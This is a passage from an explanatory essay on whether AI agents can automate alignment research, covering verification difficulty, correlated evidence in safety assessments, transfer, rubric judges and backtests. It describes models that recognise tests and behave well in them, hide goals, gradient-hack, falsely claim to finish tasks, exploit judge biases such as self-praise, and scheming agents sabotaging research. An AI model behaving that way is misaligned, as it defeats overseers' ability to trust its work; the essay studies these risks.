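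Whether the company can undo the damage depends on what the model could do when the difference appeared. If a chatbot turns out to flatter its users, the company can withdraw it and retrain it. The decisive test of a system that could take control away from people would be to give it a real chance to do so, and Carlsmith agrees that nobody can run this test safely. Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. He suggests that a task may be fuzzy partly because it may lack safe feedback from real outcomes.

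Carlsmith thinks experiments could still provide an answer, because people often make good predictions about situations they haven't observed. For example, he can be confident before handing Bob a butcher's knife that Bob won't stab him with it. But many people like Bob have had access to knives, whereas there is no record of how models behave with a power that no model has had before. A capable enough model might also recognise the tests and deliberately behave well in them, which Carlsmith accepts is a crucial problem. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a real opportunity differs from a test in a way that affects the model's behaviour, which seems most likely for models that can tell the two apart.

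### How mistakes get past reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps people align the next. Each round ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. They argue that, even assuming the agents doing the research aren't scheming, this assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong, leading a company to release a misaligned model by mistake.

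For some alignment questions, researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model, and have to judge how much these reveal about the real question. Work that looks clear-cut also involves many small judgements. An agent that tries to provoke bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to set up, how to interpret what happens and how to present the results, and all of these choices affect the final assessment.

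Training can then make the remaining mistakes harder to find. If people reward the research they approve of, agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, but get no signal to avoid the rest. For example, if an agent's papers contain 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, they miss 26 mistakes, 18 of them subtle.

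If training removes each type of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next batch of papers contains 8 obvious mistakes and 18 subtle ones, of which reviewers find 9 and miss 17. They find 88% fewer mistakes than before but miss only 35% fewer, so the papers have improved much less than the reviewers would think. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could also make mistakes harder to spot, which this example leaves out.

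Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, so the model under test can tell that it is being tested. Models can work out who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from details that no reviewer would think to check. Agents produce research faster than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. Methods for aligning very capable systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

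Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the metrics too, and a flaw in one metric would then affect every later study that uses it. People also design flawed metrics. In the April experiments by Wen and colleagues, agents raised their score on one such metric, performance gap recovered, without using the weak teacher at all.

The evidence for undetected mistakes is necessarily thin, because nobody can count the errors that nobody has caught. Agents do make false claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but they say that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. They suggest that one team could prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team uses agents to help look for them. This would show which planted errors get through review,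 though errors that agents make by accident might be different.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper is right about its own experiment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Their example is the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. They give no numbers for this example, so the ones below are invented.

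In a simple example, the odds that a model has a hidden goal start at 1 to 1. A model without one always produces a reassuring paper, and a model with one does so half the time. Each reassuring paper therefore halves the odds of a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

The shared theory might also be false, in which case the papers would have looked reassuring whether or not the model had a hidden goal. If the chance of that is 20%, a model with a hidden goal produces ten reassuring papers with probability 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2, or about 0.201. A model without one still always produces them, so the probability of a hidden goal after ten papers is 0.201 / (0.201 + 1), or about 17%.

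| Reassuring papers | Chance of a hidden goal if the papers are independent | Chance of a hidden goal if the shared theory may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

More papers of the same kind barely help after the first ten, because almost all of the remaining 17% chance of a hidden goal comes from the case in which the papers carry no information. The ten results should even raise readers' estimate of the chance that the theory is false from 20% to 33%, because an unbroken run of good results is more likely if the papers can't detect a hidden goal. Testing the theory itself would help much more. If a test had first cut the 20% chance that the theory is false to 2%, the same ten papers would leave about a 2% chance of a hidden goal.

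The result also depends on how much a false theory would weaken the papers' evidence. If each paper still reduced the odds by a tenth when the theory was false, the chance of a hidden goal would be about 7%. That is lower than 17% but still more than 60 times the figure for independent papers.

People who work separately may make different assumptions, whereas copies of one model share parameters and training data. Human reviewers also share biases, and researchers in a field use similar methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these connections, such as two papers using the same technique, are easy to find, but others aren't.

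Comparing papers in pairs can completely miss a connection among them. For example, if three papers each have a 50% chance of being wrong and the number of wrong papers is always odd, learning that one is wrong doesn't change the odds for either of the others considered individually. But all three are wrong 25% of the time, twice as often as if their errors were independent.

Connections between papers can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, known as gradient hacking, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. An agent could pick a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust its choice.

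Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, raised the same problem in response to a post by Leike. In a comment under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, he argues that similar models make similar errors and that no independent check exists to catch them. Because the errors occur throughout the research process, nobody can isolate them. Pfau thinks Leike's question of whether models can do fuzzy tasks well enough makes this risk easy to miss. A model could do such tasks better than most people on average and still repeat the same mistake across a thousand papers.

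### Why capabilities research may automate first

Griffin argues that the key question for safety is whether agents can take over alignment research as fast as they take over capabilities research. If capabilities researchers miss a misleading benchmark result, they may waste a training run, but they can start another. A misleading safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model, and the company might not get a second attempt.

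A small difference in the share of work that is hard to judge could make a large difference to speed. For example, people might have to do 10% of capabilities research and 30% of alignment research themselves because nobody can check that work well enough. (These shares are also invented.) If agents did everything else, output per person could rise tenfold in capabilities research but only 3.3-fold in alignment research. Alignment research would speed up but still fall behind.

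Carlsmith worries most about scenarios in which AI systems speed up AI development while the work of making them safe still depends on a small number of people working at human speed. He therefore thinks holding back capabilities is extremely important, and would be even if agents could do alignment research well.

The difference will vary between kinds of work within each field. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research on seven factors that affect how much automation could speed them up. It draws on the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks red teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour) and designing evaluations are easier to automate than threat modelling (working out how AI could cause harm) or insight-based interpretability research (studying a model's internals). Alignment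 experiments also often need less computing, so some areas of safety could move faster than some areas of capabilities.

According to Carlsmith, some people think conceptual work is basically the only kind of alignment work that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will require a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. If he is right, alignment research could fall behind only moderately at first, with the most serious delays coming later.

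### Whether other sciences will solve the problem

Every field that wants to use agents has to tell good work from bad. Capabilities researchers already deal with reward hacking, and an agent that tells them what they want to hear could lead them to adopt a bad plan. Companies would like agents to find cancer treatments and write business strategies, but it can take years to learn whether a treatment or strategy works.

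Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. Companies can earn a lot of money by learning to judge such work, so they will work hard at it, and some of their methods should also work for alignment. He thinks that by the time agents can match top researchers in fields like biology and physics, there will be good reason to be optimistic about alignment research too.

But Carlsmith sees limits to this reassurance. Companies may automate capabilities research first and biology much later, when AI is already far more powerful and little time is left for alignment. They may also get agents to do well in fields where work is hard to check mainly by training them on scored tasks until their general ability is high enough. That could require more powerful systems, which may be more likely to scheme.

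Commercial pressure works best when somebody eventually finds out whether the product is good. People can see whether patients recover or a business strategy makes money, but they never find out whether a model would have misused a power it never had. Companies therefore have strong reasons to improve how they judge normal science, but they may get much less practice with questions such as whether a model has hidden goals.

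### The dispute over concepts in ordinary science

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science relies heavily on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would have given the same figure. The commenter believed that the shorter figure measured how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that researchers had wrongly assumed reabsorption cleared it.

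A researcher who trusted only experiments might conclude that the answer depends on the method. To find the mistake, someone has to suspect that an experiment doesn't measure what researchers think it does. The commenter expected some of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research to have this fault.

Carlsmith agreed that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but answered that his categories are about how people can check the result. It takes insight to suspect that the one-millisecond figure measures the wrong thing, but if an AI suggested it, researchers could probably test it. The commenter replied that this covers only the suggestions that the AI actually makes. If someone asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key idea, they can usually check any idea it names, but they can't check an answer that the paper looks good. This is like Wentworth's problem with security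 holes, where confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none are left.

Carlsmith compared getting good alignment research from an AI to asking it for a new model architecture that makes training more efficient. Researchers can test the architectures it suggests, but they face a similar problem in getting it to suggest good ones. This problem therefore did not seem to him to make alignment harder than other fields. The participants in the discussion agreed that market pressure will push companies to make AI good at conceptual thinking, since normal science needs it.

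Carlsmith's comparison with capabilities research seems mostly right, because agents that miss key ideas will be worse at improving capabilities too. But missing a good architecture only slows progress, while missing a flaw in a safety argument could lead to the release of a dangerous model. The objection also suggests that empirical alignment research is harder to automate than it looks. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents ran hundreds of experiments with little trouble but drew conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

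Another commenter thought the three categories were a distraction, and that Carlsmith should simply have discussed how easy progress is to verify. The commenter argued that some scientists can work out the truth from indirect hints, then gather increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Bad ideas in philosophy survive, on this view, because nobody can gather that kind of evidence against them. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to explain where it comes from. On either account, the people who are right about a hidden goal may be unable to convince the others in time.

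### Using checkable research to judge the rest

Carlsmith's most distinctive argument for optimism is that agents can start with empirical alignment research, do a huge amount of it, and use some of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, they could test these methods on questions where experts know the answer. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce the results with the model's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test which methods help those people do better.

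Carlsmith argues that the plan isn't circular, though it may seem to require conceptual research to build an AI that can do conceptual research. He says people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He adds that people wouldn't have to know the true answer to every conceptual question at this stage. They would need to judge well enough to get work as good as the best human researchers', and agents could then do enough of it to get closer to the truth.

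The hardest part of the plan is moving from the test questions to the real ones. Someone has to judge whether a method that helps physicists with string theory will also help people recognise a hidden goal in a model more capable than themselves. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people agree less about the answers. If all the experiments assume that success on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them, running a thousand experiments has the same weakness as the ten papers. Researchers can reduce this doubt by testing methods on very different subjects and looking for where they fail, but they can't remove it completely.

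Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case for such an AI, meaning a structured argument that it is safe to use, would be partly conceptual, because people would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He notes the same of nuclear energy and aerospace, where people rely on safety cases despite the need for judgement. But engineers in those fields can compare their estimates with decades of accidents and near misses, while alignment researchers have no such record for systems more capable than people.

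The plan would be riskier if the agents doing the research were scheming, because they might sabotage their work or hold back their best ideas. Carlsmith still expects to get more useful empirical research than conceptual research from such agents, since experiments and mathematics limit how far they can mislead people. He finds the prospect of using them scary, and would do so only temporarily, to produce enough alignment research to rule out scheming in later models.

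## Transfer from scored tasks and better scoring of unscored ones

AI companies have two ways to get agents to do research that nobody can score quickly. They can train agents on tasks that have a score and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that don't, which researchers call transfer or generalization. Or they can develop a better way to score the research itself, for example by having an AI model grade it against a checklist. If either approach works well, agents could take over this research soon after they take over research that is quick to score.

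### The argument over transfer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for transfer in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He compares reinforcement learning with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at predicting it didn't help much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks. On this view, developers need enough variety in scored tasks for the model to generalize, not a scored task for every skill.

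Patel objected that Amodei's emphasis on checking suggests he doubts that models generalize, since people get good at things with and without clear feedback. Amodei answered that models already show "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but gave no measurements. He still expects checkable work to be automated first. He thinks models will be able to do software engineering end to end within one or two years. His small remaining doubt, even over ten years, is about tasks like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with him but adds that skills also work, "albeit less well," outside the range of training.

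Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for alignment research. They accept that models do some fuzzy tasks well, such as writing. But people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models directly on human ratings, and the skill need not have transferred from mathematics or code. Developers have no such ratings where human judgement is systematically flawed.

Alternatively, developers could train an agent on a similar task that is easier to score. For example, a company that wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might learn a lot about what drives models' behaviour, but if those tests measure honesty badly, it learns to predict misleading results. To find out whether the skill transferred, someone would have to grade the experiments the agent designs, which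 nobody can do. Bowkis and colleagues think this problem could be solved by either a theory of generalization good enough to predict transfer without measuring it or a better way to grade the real task.

Amodei's comparison illustrates their point. Researchers knew that GPT-1 generalized poorly and that GPT-2 did better because they could measure how well each model predicted other kinds of text. Alignment researchers have no such measurement of whether an agent has correctly judged a model's hidden goals.

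### What experiments on transfer have measured

Transfer among checkable tasks is well supported. A typical example is *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), which describes training an open coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on only 1,700 tasks and testing it on six other coding benchmarks. The model improved on all six, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain was on a benchmark of very long projects, where it solved five of 20 tasks instead of one. On tasks the model solved only after training, the researchers compared its work before and after. It had started to write tests from the task's requirements instead of from its own code, and to build its own reference answers when it was given none. These habits might also help with work that is harder to check, but the paper doesn't show this, because all six benchmarks are scored automatically.

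In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how well training transfers to a task without a right answer. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, on 5,000 prompts each, varying where the prompts came from and what produced the reward. For some copies, a program or a small model compared the final answer with the correct one. For others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. They then tested every copy on mathematics and on open-ended conversation, where they measured how often another AI model judged the copy's answers better than a rival's.

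| Training prompts | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many fields | Correct answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
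| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics alone produced 45% as much gain on AlpacaEval 2 as training on conversation did, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. This is transfer from a checkable task to a fuzzy one, as Amodei would expect. But some of the gain may come from a base model learning to answer questions, which almost any training would teach it. Transfer also went the other way, since the model trained only on conversation did about as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics.

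The results support Amodei's argument about variety less clearly. Prompts from many fields transferred slightly better than mathematics prompts. But General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model of the same size trained with 46 times as many prompts from many fields, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. Whatever the prompts, training with a correct-answer reward led to much lower conversation scores than training with a reward model.

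A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores throughout but ranked the models in the same order. However, the models were small and wrote single responses without extended reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that work for days. Conversation is also easy to supervise in the sense Bowkis and colleagues use, since a model trained on human preferences can judge it reasonably well. Yin and colleagues could measure transfer only because they had a usable judge, which they could also have used to train on the task directly.

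### Rubrics and AI judges

The simplest way to score open-ended work is to give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the specific question. The judge decides whether the work meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met, sometimes with more weight on the important ones.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied this to research plans, since testing a plan by carrying it out is slow and expensive. They had a language model read thousands of published papers and extract from each a research goal and ten things a good plan should contain. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal and wrote a plan of at most 750 words. An unchanged copy of the same model graded the plan against those ten things.

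Twenty-five experts then compared plans by the trained and untrained models for 100 machine-learning goals, though nobody carried out the plans. Three experts spent up to 45 minutes each on every goal. Comparing the two models therefore took up to 225 hours, which is why nobody trains on expert ratings of this kind. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the trained model won only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility, so its plans had become more thorough and also more complicated.

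The gains also transferred between fields, at least according to AI judges. A model that trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. These judges are noisy, however. On the machine-learning plans, the majority verdict of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. (Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 0.297 corresponds to about 65%.)

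The grader had a rubric drawn from the finished paper, so it could mark plans that it couldn't have written. Kim uses the term "privileged information" for help that makes grading possible but that nobody can produce from the problem and the proposed solution alone. No finished paper can supply the rubric for a question that is still unanswered, so this kind of grading also depends on transfer from finished research to new research.

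#### How models learn to please the judge

Goel and colleagues saw the reward drift away from quality during training. After about 120 steps, the model's own grader kept giving higher scores, but its scores no longer agreed with those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The plans had started to include superfluous details that may have raised the weaker grader's scores. The researchers used the version of the model from step 100.

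Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones.

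A better judge helps a lot, but both judges failed in the same ways. In about a third of the cases, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted an answer that did only one. In others, the judge credited a claim the answer never made, or accepted an answer because it was on roughly the right topic.

The rubric's flaws are more worrying. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the untrained model, while judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so long answers full of claims did well. A stronger judge can't fix this, because it is applying the rubric correctly.

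Researchers have found partial remedies. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the model was to write the same answers with and without seeing the rubric. When the gap between the two probabilities stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had usually stopped rising too, so developers can tell when to end training without running a panel. But the panel also used the rubric, so this signal wouldn't detect problems that the rubric leaves out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model gains less from exploiting any single loophole. The method raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

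### Splitting a judgement, and debate

A rubric splits one hard judgement into many easier ones. But the results of Mahmoud and colleagues show that the parts may still be too coarse for the judge, and that work with good marks on every part may not be good overall.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and the hope is that a judge can settle it by checking only the step on which they disagree. Suppose one step of a 1,024-step proof is wrong. If the model arguing against the proof says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on, the debate reaches a single step after ten rounds, and the judge has to check only that step.

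Splitting a task into parts and judging each one works for deductive arguments because the whole argument fails if any step fails. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment instead combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, which may share a hidden assumption, and no single step decides the answer. Existing methods also assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but experts may disagree even about a single part, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next model. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

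They suggest testing such methods on tasks that an expert can grade but a non-expert can't, to measure how much debate, for example, improves the non-expert's verdicts. They also propose a way to score summaries of large bodies of research. One agent would condense the research into a few new results, and another would try to predict the original conclusions from them. The condensation would score higher when those predictions were more accurate. This would automate scoring for a task that normally needs judgement, but a condensation that preserved a mistake shared across the research would also score well.

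### Backtests on finished research

In a backtest, a model makes a research decision that people have already made, using only what they knew at the time. The model must not have seen the outcome in training, so researchers use papers published after its training data ends.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested eight models. For each question, they gave the model the goal and main results of a recent machine-learning paper and two directions for future work, one from the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. They asked every question twice, with the options swapped, and counted a match only if the model picked the authors' direction both times. The models matched 45% to 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

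In a pilot with ten people, 61% of answers agreed with the authors, but guessing would give 50% because each person saw a question in only one order. Scored the same way, the best model would have agreed with the authors about 75% of the time and the weakest between 54% and 59%. This comparison, which Trehan and Chopra avoid, is loose because people answered only 23 of the 80 questions.

A program could also score 80% on the test, more than any of the models, by always picking the direction closer in wording and topic to the project description. The authors' direction was the closer one in 64 of the 80 pairs. This shortcut does little harm to the test as a measurement, since the models clearly weren't using it consistently. But if the test were used as a training reward, a model could raise its score by learning to match text.

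*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a harder version, in which models write their own proposals. Six models read the literature in four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what those fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at having the same ideas. They often identified a field's tasks and methods but rarely the specific approach that people later took.

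Neither test shows whether the models' choices were worse. Researchers may have picked the less promising direction for their paper, and a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 would score nothing in *IdeaTaste*. Trehan and Chopra therefore treat the researchers' choice as a reference point, not the right answer.

#### Training on the research record

Some developers use the record to train judgement as well as to test it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards and trained models to predict which idea in each pair had scored higher. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 77%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 20% probably reflects answers in an unusable form, and the useful gain is closer to 27 points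 than 57.

Leaderboards cover only ideas that a benchmark can rank. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a model on citations instead, which exist for research of every kind. The model could judge papers from later years and from fields it hadn't trained on. Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect author visibility and journal prestige more than research quality, and that they take years to accumulate. The model's gains held up in comparisons of papers with similar authors and institutions, which answers part of this objection, but citations would still favor papers that make a fashionable mistake.

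Backtests are also hard to build. Trehan and Chopra began with 41 papers from three months and could use only 19. Each new model has probably been trained on the papers used to test the last one, so new papers are needed each time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models, because more research has been published since their training data ended. Even a large archive contains only questions that people have managed to settle.

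### Planting a known flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model, as Marks and colleagues did with hidden objectives. Working out what is wrong with the model then has a known answer, and agents could practise it many times.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in the judge instead of the model. They added a bonus to a normal AI judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself:

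training score = normal judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The researchers recorded both parts separately, so they could see when a rising score no longer meant better answers. They planted four biases in the scoring and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two kinds of task. On medical questions, the model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench benchmark before training and 47.4 after training with the normal judge. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1, below its starting score.

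Some biases took much longer to exploit than others. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words after 116 steps, for a certain format after 301 and for self-praise after 478. Wang and colleagues explain the order by how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. If good answers contain the feature more often than bad ones, training for quality also reinforces the feature. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the model had to discover separately that self-praise was rewarded.

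In two of the eight combinations, the model never exploited the bias during the experiment, but Wang and colleagues suspect it would have with more training. If they are right, a judge can look sound only because training ended before the model found the judge's weakness.

The experiment also shows why scores on planted flaws are hard to interpret. Some flaws showed up sooner than others, so the results depended on which ones the researchers chose, and researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of. Wang and colleagues also planted one bias at a time, while an ordinary judge has many at once, and their "normal" judge presumably had some too.

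### A task that looked uncheckable

The methods described so far look for a better check, but sometimes the attempts are the problem. For example, the 12 models in *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tried to reproduce the experiment with which Irving and colleagues introduced debate. In that experiment, a small network called the judge learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two programs then take turns revealing pixels of a new image, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each plans its moves by searching through possible continuations. The essay marks each attempt against 14 requirements.

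GPT-3 went wrong almost immediately. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made basic mistakes, and GPT-4 Turbo filled in the hard parts with placeholders. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to build a real search and debate, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying program cooperate with the honest one. Most attempts from GPT-5 onward substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

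A verdict of right or wrong hides this kind of progress. If a model has an 80% chance of meeting each of the 14 requirements, independently of the others, it meets all 14 only 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). At 90% it does so 23% of the time, and at 95% about half the time. The model improves steadily, but someone who looks only at complete successes sees almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

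The author suggests that people who now judge models' research ideas as uniformly useless may be missing progress in the same way.

That is possible, but one reproduction is weak evidence for it. The experiment had been public since 2018, so later models may have seen more discussion of it or code for it. The author also chose the example knowing that the newest models succeed at it, so it can't show how common steady progress is.

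The task is also mostly programming, so a reader can check the requirements in the code. Even so, the program with the missing minus sign might meet nearly every requirement and still not test debate at all. It would be more informative to write the checklists now, for research tasks that no model can yet do, and see whether rising scores are followed by work that experts accept.
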